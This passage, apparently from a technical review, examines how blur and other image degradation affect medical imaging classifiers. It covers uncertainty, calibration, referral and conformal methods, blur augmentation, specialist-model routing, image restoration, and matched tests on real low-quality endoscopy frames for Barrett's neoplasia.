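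The network was also less certain about naturally poor photographs. In one collection, average uncertainty was 0.75 (standard deviation 0.22) for 69 poor photographs and 0.30 (standard deviation 0.12) for 125 good ones. If uncertainty were normally distributed in both groups, a threshold of 0.5 would flag about 87% of the poor photographs and 5% of the good ones. The differences were smaller but significant in two other collections, where the poor photographs were specifically blurred or unsharp. One of these contained only 18 pairs, and some of the poor photographs differed only slightly from the good ones.

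The individual examples partly ease the concern about confident errors. When most of a retina was hidden and the network found no lesion in the rest, it graded the eye as healthy but with high uncertainty. Confident errors mostly had other causes, such as one type of lesion that looked like another, or dust on the camera lens that looked like a lesion.

Referral of the most uncertain photographs also improved the results. Araújo and colleagues measured agreement with the human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It counts large errors more heavily than small ones. Kappa on the Kaggle test photographs was 0.74, rising to about 0.80 without the most uncertain quarter and about 0.82 without the most uncertain half. This collection mixes sharp and poor photographs, so the improvement can't be credited to detecting blur alone.

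The variance was less reliable as a measure of how unfamiliar an image was. Images of the colon, skin, eye surgery and breast tissue all had higher average uncertainty than retinal photographs, but the breast tissue slides came closest, even though they look nothing like a retina. Araújo and colleagues suggest that the small dark cell nuclei resemble retinal lesions. An unfamiliar image can therefore get a fairly low uncertainty if its details look like something in the network's training images.

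### Calibration on degraded retinal photographs

Ishihara and Matsumoto (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of ResNet, Swin-Transformer, and MLP-Mixer under Unique Distribution Shifts*, measured AUC and calibration under blur. They trained three network designs to detect moderate or worse retinopathy, using EyePACS, a collection of 35,126 photographs. The designs were ResNet; Swin-Transformer, which divides the image into small patches and gradually merges them; and MLP-Mixer, which combines information from patches using only simple layers in which every input connects to every output.

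They kept a tenth of the photographs for testing and degraded them with uneven lighting, spots like those from dust on the lens, or a Gaussian blur with a little random noise. They used a variant of the usual calibration error that chooses the number of groups automatically to reduce bias. The ranges below cover the different sizes of each model design.

| Design | AUC, clean | AUC, blurred | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, blurred |
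|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Transformer | 0.912–0.923 | 0.881–0.918 | 0.012–0.023 | 0.023–0.042 |
| ResNet | 0.889–0.904 | 0.821–0.860 | 0.012–0.034 | 0.019–0.043 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.812–0.831 | 0.785–0.812 | 0.023–0.026 | 0.036–0.054 |

Blur worsened calibration in every network, by 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points. The design that lost the most AUC did not consistently have the largest increase in calibration error. The ResNets' AUC fell by 0.030 to 0.083, but at least one had almost no change in calibration error. The MLP-Mixers lost at most 0.027 in AUC, while their calibration error rose by 1.4 to 2.8 points. Spots worsened the ResNets' calibration more than blur did, raising the error to as much as 0.103.

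The increases in calibration error under blur look small, but Ishihara and Matsumoto used a single blur setting, which they acknowledge may have been weak. Calibration error measures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so these figures don't show whether the networks became overconfident or underconfident.

A low calibration error does not mean the probabilities are useful. About 20% of the EyePACS photographs show moderate or worse retinopathy. A program that gave every photograph a disease probability of 0.20 would have almost no calibration error, yet its AUC would be 0.5. If strong blur pushed a network towards giving every patient the same probability, its calibration could improve as it stopped distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones.

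### Chest X-rays that blur until they are unrecognisable

Uncertainty can also stay flat when an image has lost nearly all its detail. In *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024) showed this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. The network gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number, and the average standard deviation is used as the measure of uncertainty.

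Catoni and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels. They then applied increasingly strong Gaussian blur or pixel noise to X-rays. The uncertainty stayed low and almost constant, even when the original X-ray was no longer recognisable. It was also low for an artificial image made by averaging all the X-rays, although this image contained no information about any individual patient.

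Adding one variable, s, which multiplies the whole rebuilt image, corrected this. s becomes small when an image has little contrast or does not resemble anything the network can rebuild. When s is close to zero, the other variables have little effect on the result, and training pushes their standard deviations back towards the values they would have without any image. With this change, uncertainty rose steadily with both blur and noise.

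The autoencoder makes no diagnosis, so its uncertainty is not the same as a classifier's, but the experiment shows that a network's uncertainty can be mathematically well defined and still fail to respond to blur. In similar tests with merged images of handwritten digits and with images from outside the training collection, Catoni and colleagues found that adding Monte Carlo dropout to the standard autoencoder did not correct its uncertainty.

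### A blur setting that is not a blur test

The blur constant in the benchmark by Band and colleagues is a setting for preparing the images, not a severity level. For every training and test photograph, the software rescales the image so that the retina has a radius of 300 pixels, applies a local Gaussian blur, and trims the edge.

Retinal software often uses a step like this to even out the lighting. The software blurs a copy of the photograph to find the average colour around each pixel, then subtracts that average, which makes small details stand out. Leibig and colleagues also subtracted the local average colour to enhance contrast. A larger σ in this step changes which details the software emphasises, but doesn't necessarily make the photograph less sharp.

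Band and colleagues varied the strength of the smoothing and examined its effect on performance and uncertainty. But they prepared the training and test photographs in the same way, so the experiment can't show how a network trained on sharp images responds to blurred ones. In one of their two main tests, they trained networks on photographs from the United States and tested them on photographs from India. In the other, they left severe disease out of the training set and tested whether the networks could recognise it.

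### Recent methods

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made referral more precise, but the three studies below provide only indirect evidence about blur.

In *MedProbCLIP*, Elallaf, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on chest X-rays and their written reports. It represents each X-ray and each report by a bell curve with a learned variance, whereas most such models use a single point. Its main task is to match X-rays with their reports, in either direction. The model ranked the correct report first for 21.0% of X-rays, compared with 17.1% for the best competing model.

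Elallaf and colleagues had each model skip the searches where its uncertainty was highest and measured how the error rate changed with the share of searches it answered. MedProbCLIP had the lowest or second-lowest error rate over the whole range. The error rate of PCME++, an older model that also learns a variance, rose quickly as it answered more searches. PCME++ did worse than two models that don't learn a variance, so learning one doesn't guarantee useful uncertainty estimates.

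In a separate test, Elallaf and colleagues applied Gaussian blur at several levels and measured how often each model still found the right match. MedProbCLIP's results changed the most smoothly. At some levels, competing models kept a larger share of their performance on clean images, which Elallaf and colleagues attribute to unstable rankings rather than robustness. They did not let the models skip uncertain searches on blurred X-rays, so the results don't show whether the learned variance identifies the errors that blur causes.

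#### Sets of possible grades

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses that should contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) applied it to the five grades of diabetic retinopathy in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*.

In its simplest form, the method takes labelled photographs that the network did not train on and calculates 1 − p for each, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct grade. Hasan and colleagues used 366 photographs from APTOS, an Indian collection. For a target of 90%, the method sorts the 366 values and uses the 331st smallest as its threshold. For a new photograph, it calculates 1 − p for every possible grade and includes those with values no higher than the threshold. If the threshold were 0.8, the set would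 contain every grade with a probability of at least 0.2.

The 90% guarantee applies only if new photographs come from the same distribution as the 366. Hasan and colleagues tested it on IDRiD, a collection from another Indian eye clinic with a different camera and more severe disease. They also tried a method that adds grades in order of probability until it reaches a threshold, and an ordinal method that starts with the most likely grade and adds only neighbouring ones. With EfficientNet-B0 as the classifier and a target of 90%, the results were:

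| Method | Sets with the right grade, APTOS | Sets with the right grade, IDRiD | IDRiD, severe disease only | Grades per set, APTOS | Grades per set, IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2% | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| In order of probability | 92.8% | 71.0% | 43.1% | 1.36 | 1.65 |
| Ordinal | 94.0% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 1.51 | 1.87 |

The sets became larger on IDRiD, so uncertainty rose on the less familiar photographs, but not nearly enough. The simplest method left out the right grade for a third of the photographs and for 70% of those with severe disease. Severe disease made up about 5% of the training photographs but 18% of IDRiD. The ordinal method was better for severe disease because it often included the grade next to the network's first choice.

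Hasan and colleagues say they did not run a valid test with blur, so their results don't show how large these failures would be on blurred images. But blur could cause the same confident errors in their method. If blur erased the lesions and the network gave "no disease" a probability of 0.95, a threshold of 0.8 would produce a set containing only that grade.

#### Abstaining on single findings

A chest X-ray can show several abnormalities at once, and a network's uncertainty may differ between them. In *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) calculated a separate entropy for each of four findings: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, fluid in the lungs (oedema), and consolidation, where fluid or other material replaces the air in part of a lung. They rejected predictions whose entropy was above a threshold set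 on held-out images, using either one threshold for all findings or one for each. They also tested a rule that rejects predictions whose confidence interval includes 0.5. The entropy rule gave the higher average AUC on the remaining predictions.

Their entropy rule accepts an image if at least one of the four predictions has an entropy below its threshold. This could let many useless images through. Oedema was present in only 1.6% of their X-rays, so a calibrated network that could extract no information from a badly blurred X-ray would give oedema a probability of about 0.016, which has an entropy of 0.12 bits. With any shared threshold above 0.12 bits, the rule would accept that image on the oedema prediction alone. A separate, lower threshold for rare findings could reduce the problem.

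A blog post by Yesil (2026), *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, summarises what appears to be the journal version of this work, in which the system defers only the uncertain findings to a radiologist. When the system kept 70% of its predictions and deferred the other 30%, balanced accuracy on one large collection rose by 0.07 to 0.09, and balanced error fell by 25 to 36%. The improvement also held on collections from other hospitals, but neither account describes a test with blurred X-rays.

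### What a test of uncertainty should measure

A rise in average uncertainty under blur is weak evidence that uncertainty can flag errors, because the rise may be on images the model classifies correctly. Suppose two networks each misclassify 200 of 1,000 blurred images. Both give 200 images an entropy of 0.9 bits and the other 800 an entropy of 0.2 bits, so average entropy is 0.34 bits for both, up from 0.24 bits on sharp images. If the clinic refers the 200 images with high entropy, it catches every error when those are the images the network misclassified, but none when the network classified them all correctly.

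| Network | Errors among the 200 referred | Errors among the 800 kept | Accuracy on the images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 40 | 95% |
| B | 20 | 180 | 77.5% |
| Referral at random | 40 | 160 | 80% |

Average uncertainty rises by the same amount in both networks, but referral makes network A much safer and network B slightly worse.

Researchers can detect this difference by measuring how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones. The usual score is an AUC calculated with the network's errors in place of diseased cases and its uncertainty in place of the disease score. In the example, this AUC is 0.88 for network A and 0.44 for network B, with ties counted as half.

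A good test would report this score at every level of blur, together with calibration error and accuracy after referral, because each covers a weakness of the others. Calibration error can be low even when the network gives every patient the same probability. The error-detection score depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so it would stay the same if they all fell by half and no image reached the referral threshold any more. Accuracy after referral reflects what the clinic would experience, but it can be high because the network refers most patients, so researchers should also report how many it refers.

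Band and colleagues refer a fixed share of the most uncertain photographs, for example 20%, and then assess the model on the rest. If all the test images are equally blurred, this method still refers 20% of them, even when no image is uncertain enough to trigger a clinic's alarm. Researchers can avoid this by setting the threshold once on sharp images and keeping it for the blurred ones. They can also mix sharp and blurred images in one test set and check whether the blurred ones are more likely to exceed the threshold. Band and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for photographs from different countries.

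Results after referral should include sensitivity for each disease or grade, because accuracy on the remaining images can stay high even if the network confidently misses every case of a rare disease.

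## Experiments with training on blurred images and specialist models

To make a classifier more accurate on blurred images, developers can train one network or several specialised ones on such images, or use software to sharpen each image before classification. Referring uncertain cases to a specialist doesn't improve the classifier itself. Experiments with training and sharpening also give a rough idea of how much of the lost accuracy can be recovered, because training can correct distribution shift but can't restore evidence that blur has destroyed.

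### Blur augmentation

Augmentation means altering training images at random so that the network meets more variety than the collection contains. In blur augmentation, the software draws a new σ each time it shows the network an image, applies the blur and keeps the original label. A photograph of a diseased retina might appear sharp in one round of training, at σ = 1 in the next and at σ = 3 in a later one, always with the label "diseased". Signs that vanish under light blur then become less useful to the network than signs that survive. (Developers can also train on naturally imperfect images, such as varied endoscopy frames.)

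If blur erases every sign of disease but the image keeps its "diseased" label, a network learns to assign some probability of disease to images that show no lesion. Suppose a training set has 500 diseased and 500 healthy images, and the software blurs a fifth of each group so heavily that no lesion remains visible. Of the 600 images that then show no lesion, 100 are labelled "diseased". A network that can't distinguish blurred images from sharp ones would learn to give all 600 a disease probability of about 17%. A network that can would learn to give the sharp images without lesions a probability near zero and the blurred images 50%, and a clinic could use that 50% score as a warning.

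To test augmentation, Di Salvo and colleagues trained ResNet18 on the MedMNIST+ collections and measured its AUC on the degraded test images. For each training image, the software randomly picked one defect from the collection's list, or no defect, and a strength between the settings for levels 1 and 5. The chest X-ray list has 13 defects, so the software degraded about 93% of the chest X-ray training images but applied Gaussian blur to only 7%.

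They compared this with three general methods. MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, and RandAugment applies common changes in colour, contrast or sharpness. Without any of these, the mean AUC on degraded images was 84.1 out of 100.

| Training method | Mean AUC gain on degraded images (points) |
|---|---|
| CutMix | 1.0 |
| MixUp | 2.7 |
| RandAugment | 3.9 |
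| MedMNIST-C defects, without the tested family | 4.0 |
| All MedMNIST-C defects | 9.2 |

Di Salvo and colleagues obtained the 4.0 figure by sorting the defects into five families (digital, noise, blur, colour and task-specific), leaving one family out of training and testing on that family.

The 9.2 figure overstates how well the network would handle defects its developers had not foreseen, because the same code produced the training and test defects over the same range of strengths. Leaving the tested family of defects out of training removes more than half of the gain. On tissue microscopy, the gain fell from 9.3 points to 0.9. The remaining gain is hardly larger than that from RandAugment, which requires no knowledge of medical equipment. The network trained without the tested family did better than RandAugment in five of the 12 collections, worse in six and equally well in one.

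Even the 4.0 figure may slightly overstate how much training on other defects helps. Pixelation belongs to the digital family, but it removes fine detail much as blur does, so training on it partly prepares a network for blur. The figure is also an average over all five families, so it doesn't show how much training on other defects helps with blur in particular.

One argument for the higher figure is that blur is predictable, so a developer who knows what kind a clinic's cameras produce has good reason to train on it. The result then depends on how closely the simulated blur resembles the real blur. The comparison covers only degraded images, so it doesn't show whether the training worsens performance on clean ones.

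### How many training images to blur

Blurring a small share of the training images seems to be enough to make a classifier much more accurate on blurred images. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied this share from 0 to 100% for a ResNet-18 that sorts everyday photographs into ten classes. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so the strongest blur, σ = 2, is equivalent to σ = 14 on an image 224 pixels wide. When trained only on clean photographs, the network correctly classified about 20% of photographs with this blur. When 10 to 20% of the training photographs were blurred, it correctly classified more than 80%, and blurring more of them made little difference.

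Accuracy on clean images stayed near 92% when the training blur was light (σ = 0.5). At σ = 1 and σ = 2, it fell as the share of blurred training photographs grew. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues put the drop at around 20%.

*Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations* (2024) describes a similar experiment on young children's chest X-rays, shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels.

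Researchers trained ten convolutional networks to detect pneumonia, then retrained each with blur in 20 to 100% of the training images. The original networks misclassified about 15% of the clean test images. Retraining raised this error rate by less than 3 percentage points unless at least 80% of the training images were blurred, and it caused no noticeable increase when 20% were blurred.

On blurred images, the retrained networks made significantly fewer errors than the originals (p = 0.000977). All ten networks must have improved, because this p-value, 1 in 1,024, is the smallest a one-sided test of this kind can give for ten pairs. Blurring 20% of the training images helped about as much as blurring all of them. Training on adversarial noise, which is computed to fool a network, did not help with blur.

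The experiment also varied the share of blurred test images, but this adds little information, because a network that handles blur badly can still look fairly robust when most of the images are sharp.

As the share of degraded test images grew, the original networks' precision fell while their sensitivity stayed high. This means they flagged more healthy children, which is the opposite of the bias towards negative answers that the paper suggests.

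In a further test, the researchers applied each of five defects (blur, noise, contrast changes, rotation and tilt) to a different 10% of the training images and left the other half clean. Each test image could have several defects. The retrained networks' error rate was 9.9 percentage points lower than the originals' on the X-rays and 5.2 points lower on breast ultrasound. Training on single defects therefore helped with combinations, although the study used only one strength of blur.

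### Specialist models for pathology slides

A pathology slide can be sharp in one area and blurred in another, so a single setting may not suit the whole slide. A mixture of experts is a set of networks that each handle one kind of input, plus a rule, called a router, for choosing among them. Xiang, Liu and Rantalainen (2024), in *Deep Blur Multi-Model (DeepBlurMM)*, built an early version for breast cancer slides from 916 patients in Stockholm. The task was to tell grade 1 tumours, which look most like normal tissue, from grade 3, which look least like it. They left out the ambiguous grade 2, so the task was easier than routine grading.

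They cut each slide into tiles of 598 × 598 pixels, about 0.27 mm wide, and measured the sharpness of each tile with a Laplacian filter. In its usual form, the filter compares each pixel I(x, y) with its four neighbours:

L(x, y) = I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4·I(x, y)

L is zero where brightness is constant or changes steadily, and large at abrupt edges. The sharpness score is the variance of L over the tile. Fine detail dominates the score. Stripes 4 pixels apart contribute about 400 times as much as stripes 20 pixels apart with the same contrast. The score is quick to compute, but it depends on tissue and noise as well as focus. A tile of smooth tissue can score low even in perfect focus, and random noise can raise the score of a blurred tile.

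Xiang and colleagues trained one ResNet18 on sharp tiles, one at σ = 0.5 and one at σ = 1, and tested all three at 15 levels of blur. To score a slide, they took the 75th percentile of its tile predictions. The AUCs at six of the levels were:

| σ of test tiles | Trained on sharp tiles | Trained at σ = 0.5 | Trained at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.888 | 0.878 | 0.778 |
| 1 | 0.870 | 0.873 | 0.802 |
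| 2 | 0.786 | 0.805 | 0.781 |
| 4 | 0.668 | 0.723 | 0.696 |
| 6 | 0.534 | 0.578 | 0.615 |
| 10 | 0.395 | 0.465 | 0.406 |

An AUC of 0.395 is worse than guessing. The network ranked grade 1 tumours above grade 3 tumours in about 60% of pairs, and with 916 patients this is unlikely to be due to chance. Even this much blur apparently left some information about grade in the images, but the network associated it with the wrong grade.

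The router sent tiles with a sharpness score above 25 to the first network, tiles between 2 and 25 to the second, and the rest to the third. A score of 25 corresponds to a blur of about σ = 1.5, and a score of 2 to about σ = 6.

A year later, the same team extended the method in *A mixture of experts (MoE) model to improve AI-based computational pathology prediction* (Xiang, Liu and Rantalainen, 2025). They trained ten blur specialists, at σ from 0.5 to 9, for each of three designs. The first was the earlier ResNet18. The second added an attention module, which learns how much weight to give each tile. For the third, they replaced ResNet18 with UNI, a large model pretrained on pathology images, and retrained only the attention module.

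The researchers set the router's limits by finding the best specialist at each level of blur and converting the σ values into sharpness scores. In the two attention designs, each specialist predicts the slide's grade from the tiles sent to it, and the final probability is the average of the specialists' probabilities, weighted by the number of tiles each received. If 80% of the tiles go to a specialist that gives grade 3 a probability of 0.9, and 20% go to one that gives it 0.5, the result is 0.82.

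The table shows AUCs with and without routing. The plain ResNet18 figures come from the 2024 version with three networks, which extended moderate blur to σ = 6 instead of σ = 5 and used slightly different mixtures.

| Blur in the slide | Design | Without routing | With routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All moderate | ResNet18 (2024) | 0.710 | 0.764 |
| All moderate | ResNet18 with attention | 0.702 | 0.868 |
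| All moderate | UNI with attention | 0.928 | 0.950 |
| Mixed | ResNet18 (2024) | 0.789 | 0.821 |
| Mixed | ResNet18 with attention | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Mixed | UNI with attention | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| All heavy | ResNet18 (2024) | 0.435 | 0.506 |
| All heavy | UNI with attention | 0.577 | 0.879 |

Routing helped most when the whole slide was blurred. It made little difference when most tiles were sharp or only slightly blurred, because the ordinary network had enough good tiles and could use them through attention alone. With 80% of the tiles heavily blurred, 10% moderately and 10% lightly, the UNI design without routing reached 0.861, compared with 0.577 when every tile was heavily blurred. The plain ResNet18 reached 0.533 on the same mixture.

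Xiang and colleagues also used the UNI design to predict the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and HER2, three proteins that guide breast cancer treatment. Routing raised the AUC by 0.007 to 0.019 when 80% of the tiles were lightly blurred, 10% moderately and 10% heavily, a mix they consider plausible in practice.

A further test used the 100 patients with the blurriest real slides for each task. Routing improved results for tumour grade, the progesterone receptor and HER2, but slightly worsened them for the oestrogen receptor. With 200 patients, it was better or about equal in all four tasks. This suggests the method can work outside the simulation, though the gains come from small groups of patients.

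The study doesn't show that several networks are necessary. Its baseline was trained only on sharp tiles, and it didn't test a single network trained on a mixture of sharp and blurred ones. Such a network might have achieved much of the same gain with one training run instead of eleven. The team also chose the router's limits using the same validation patients they used to measure the results, which may have slightly inflated the routed version's results.

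### Higher accuracy with more missed cancers

Retraining a classifier on noisy images can raise its accuracy but make it miss more cancers. Arriz-Jorquiera and colleagues retrained both networks in their breast ultrasound study on the type and strength of noise used in the test. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the small custom network's accuracy rose from about 46% to 72%, the same as on clean images. But both networks detected a smaller share of the cancers than before retraining.

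The two results are compatible because noise had made the custom network call too many lesions malignant. For example, if 30 of 100 lesions are malignant, a network that flags 24 of the cancers and 50 of the benign lesions is right in 44 cases. If retraining makes it flag 15 cancers and 8 benign lesions, it is right in 77 cases but misses 15 cancers instead of 6. Networks are usually trained to be right on average, and most lesions are benign. Developers can give missed cancers a higher penalty or lower the threshold for calling a lesion malignant, but they will only know to do so if they check sensitivity separately.

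These experiments used noise, and blur may not cause the same trade-off. But the scaphoid network also produced many false alarms under blur, so a retrained version would need the same check.

### Sharpening images before classification

Restoration software is meant to sharpen blurred images so that a clinic can keep its existing classifier. It can make an image more like those the classifier was trained on, but it can't recover evidence that the blur has erased.

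In *A Unified Low-level Foundation Model for Enhancing Pathology Image Quality*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model on patches from 87,810 slides. It first produces a rough restoration, then refines it with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. In 18 deblurring tests with synthetic Gaussian blur (σ from 1.5 to 3.5), its mean peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) was 27.4 dB, compared with 24.2 dB for the next best method.

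That is a clear improvement in resemblance to the original, but a PSNR of 27.4 dB still corresponds to a typical error of about 11 grey levels. Small lesions also hardly affect PSNR. In a 640 × 640 pixel image with a PSNR of 35 dB, erasing a 5 × 5 pixel microaneurysm that is 30 grey levels darker than its surroundings would lower the PSNR by about 0.01 dB. Adding a false lesion of the same size and contrast would lower it by about the same amount.

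*HalluGen* (2025) calls such plausible but incorrect structures hallucinations, and explains that restoration methods become prone to them when developers optimise for realism. It describes the danger as known but largely unstudied. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) contrasts them with familiar artefacts, such as the streaks around a metal implant, which medical professionals can often recognise as errors. Blur is visible in an unrestored image, but after restoration a doctor and a program that checks sharpness may both fail to notice that anything is wrong.

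A more useful test is to run the same classifier with and without restoration and compare the diagnoses. Onjun, Sritarapipat and Kaennakham (2026) made this comparison for noise removal in *Wavelet-Enhanced CNN for Breast Ultrasound Classification Under Speckle Noise*, but only one network design in their 108 experiments was run both ways. For deblurring, researchers would also have to count the lesions that appear or disappear, since errors in both directions could leave accuracy unchanged.

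### How much of the loss is curable

The share of the performance loss that retraining or routing recovers is a minimum estimate of the share caused by distribution shift. For the UNI design, the table uses 0.952, the best routed AUC in any scenario, as a substitute for its score on sharp slides.

| Task and degradation | Sharp or clean | Degraded, before | Degraded, after | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
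| Everyday photographs, blur of σ = 2 | 93% accuracy | about 20% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Tumour grade, heavy blur, ResNet18 (2024) | AUC 0.888 | 0.435 | 0.506 | 16% |
| Tumour grade, heavy blur, UNI (2025) | AUC 0.952 | 0.577 | 0.879 | 81% |
| Breast ultrasound, heavy noise | 72% accuracy | 46% | 72% | 100% |

None of the three networks in the 2024 tumour-grade result had trained on blur above σ = 1. Their failure under heavy blur could easily be mistaken for a sign that the blur had destroyed nearly all the evidence of grade. A stronger model, used with specialists for heavy blur, later recovered most of the lost performance on slides from the same patients.

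Retraining will not restore performance this well on every task. When Makino and colleagues retrained their networks on blurred mammograms, the networks regained performance on soft tissue lesions but not on microcalcifications. All these experiments trained and tested networks on the same kind of synthetic degradation, so the figures show what is possible when developers know exactly which degradation to expect.

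How much training on blurred images reduces performance on sharp ones depends mainly on whether the training set still includes sharp images. The ResNet18 specialists were trained only on blurred tiles, and their AUC on sharp tiles was 0.864 for the one trained at σ = 0.5, 0.776 at σ = 1 and 0.610 at σ = 5, compared with 0.887 for the ordinary network. This is distribution shift in reverse, from blurred training tiles to sharp test tiles. Routing sharp tiles to the ordinary network avoids most of this loss.

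With a single network, even a small loss of accuracy on sharp images can outweigh the gain on blurred ones if blur is rare. For example, if augmentation lowers accuracy by 1 point on sharp images and raises it by 20 points on blurred ones, overall accuracy improves only when more than about 5% of the clinic's images are blurred.

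## Tests on real low-quality images of the same patients

A matched-image test compares a classifier's results on good images and images with real faults, taken of the same part of the same patient's body. As in a test with synthetic degradation, the disease is the same in both images, and researchers can label the poor image with a diagnosis from a biopsy or from the good image.

Tests on real images give researchers less control than synthetic degradation does. A blurred frame of endoscopy video may also be darker than the sharp frame before it, or show the lesion from another angle. The σ of its blur is unknown, so researchers usually have to grade quality by eye. They also need at least two images of the same place, which are easy to get from video, possible with glass slides and retinal photographs, and hard with X-rays, because every repeat exposes the patient to more radiation.

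### Three frames from each patient

The most complete matched tests concern Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies to check for neoplasia (here, early cancer or severe precancerous change), which is easy to miss. In *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence*, Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2025) built a test set from 117 patients, 61 with neoplasia and 56 without. For each patient, a research fellow picked a good, a moderate and a poor video frame of the same position in the oesophagus, and an expert endoscopist confirmed the choice. The poorer frames had faults such as blur, bad lighting, mucus on the lining, or an oesophagus that was not fully expanded.

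They first tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on about 1,000 still images (1,011 in the abstract, 1,102 in the methods), which experts in 15 specialist hospitals had taken after careful cleaning and expansion. They then built a second system with three changes to the training and design, meant to make it more robust. All results are averages over five training runs. The abstract and the results table differ by a point in three places, and the figures below follow the table.

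| Frames | System | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Ordinary | 83% | 85% | 67% |
| Moderate | Ordinary | 80% | 62% | 78% |
| Poor | Ordinary | 71% | 47% | 83% |
| Good | Robust | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| Moderate | Robust | 93% | 87% | 84% |
| Poor | Robust | 85% | 78% | 77% |

The ordinary system missed about 9 of the 61 patients with neoplasia on good frames, 23 on moderate frames and 32 on poor ones.

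From good to moderate frames, its AUC fell by only 3 points, while its sensitivity fell by 23 and its specificity rose by 11. The system still ranked patients almost as well, but it gave lower scores overall, so fewer patients reached the threshold. This is the same kind of shift as in the invented example of a network whose scores fall under blur.

If the scores of diseased and healthy patients form two bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold to bring specificity back to 67% would give a sensitivity of about 77% on moderate frames and 63% on poor ones. By this rough estimate, the shift accounts for about 15 of the 23 points of sensitivity lost on moderate frames and 16 of the 38 lost on poor frames. The rest of the loss comes from worse separation of the two groups, which changing the threshold can't fix.

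Jong and colleagues speculate that the system had not been trained on images with blur or poor lighting, and treated these flaws as signs of healthy tissue because they are not features of neoplasia. A simpler explanation, which could also be true, is that the lesions had become harder to see, so the system flagged fewer of them.

The drops in AUC and sensitivity were statistically significant, but the tests compared the five training runs on the same 117 patients, so the p-values reflect variation between runs, not between patients. With 61 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 47% has a margin of error of about ±13 points. The 38-point fall is still far too large to be explained by which patients took part.

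### Which of the three changes helped

For the robust system, Jong and colleagues replaced the stills with about 12,000 video frames from the same group of patients. Even an expert's video contains blurred and badly lit moments. The team checked that neoplasia was visible in every frame labelled as neoplastic.

For pretraining, they also replaced ImageNet with GastroNet-5M, a collection of about 5 million unlabelled endoscopy images. The third change was a hybrid architecture that combines parts of a transformer and a convolutional network. To separate the effects, they trained three more systems with one change each.

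| Change to the ordinary system | AUC, good frames | AUC, moderate | AUC, poor | Drop, good to poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 80% | 71% | 12 points |
| Video frames only | 87% | 85% | 76% | 11 points |
| Endoscopy pretraining only | 95% | 89% | 76% | 19 points |
| Hybrid architecture only | 84% | 78% | 64% | 20 points |
| All three | 92% | 93% | 85% | 7 points |

Video frames were the only single change that reduced the drop, though measured by AUC the reduction on poor frames was tiny (p = 0.63). The benefit was clearer in sensitivity, which fell by 11 points between good and poor frames with video frames alone, compared with 38 for the ordinary system. The varied frames may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the scores from falling as image quality fell, and much less by improving the ranking of patients.

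Pretraining on endoscopy images made the drop larger, but only because it improved results on good frames so much. The system with only this change had a higher AUC than the ordinary system at every level of image quality, so a clinic would prefer it despite the larger drop.

The hybrid architecture was the only change that reduced performance when made alone, lowering the AUC on poor frames from 71% to 64%. Jong and colleagues suspect that about 1,000 images were too few, since transformers usually need a lot of training data. They report that the same architecture became more robust when combined with pretraining on GastroNet-5M, which supports this explanation. The good benchmark results of ViT-B, also a transformer with large-scale pretraining, may therefore depend on that pretraining.

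The video frames also outnumbered the stills by more than ten to one, so the benefit might have come from quantity. An experiment with equal numbers of video frames and stills showed a similar trend, which suggests that variety was the cause. But the test frames also came from video, so part of the benefit could come from training on video as such, and the ordinary system may have been at a disadvantage even on the good frames.

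Simulated degradation was a poor substitute for the varied frames. When Jong and colleagues added simulated motion blur, focal blur and lighting changes to the training images, robustness did not improve substantially. They point out that such software can't imitate mucus or a half-collapsed oesophagus.

The earlier method of retraining on degraded images does not clearly show how much of the original loss was distribution shift, because the robust system was also better on good frames. Its AUC on poor frames (85%) was even higher than the ordinary system's on good ones (83%). Comparing each system's own decline is safer. Sensitivity fell by 38 points in the ordinary system and by 10 in the robust one, so many of the lesions that the ordinary system missed on poor frames must still have been detectable there.

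### The follow-up study

The ordinary ResNet-50 was an experimental system trained on little data. *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett's neoplasia* (Jong, van Eijck van Heslinga and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, tested two more fully developed systems. The older, CADe 1.0 (for computer-aided detection), is a small convolutional network that the group trained on about 14,000 high-quality images from some 2,500 patients. CADe 2.0 has a hybrid architecture more than six times as large and was trained on about 39,000 images, including some 16,000 video frames of varied quality. It also differs in its pretraining, its data augmentation and how it learns from experts' outlines of each lesion.

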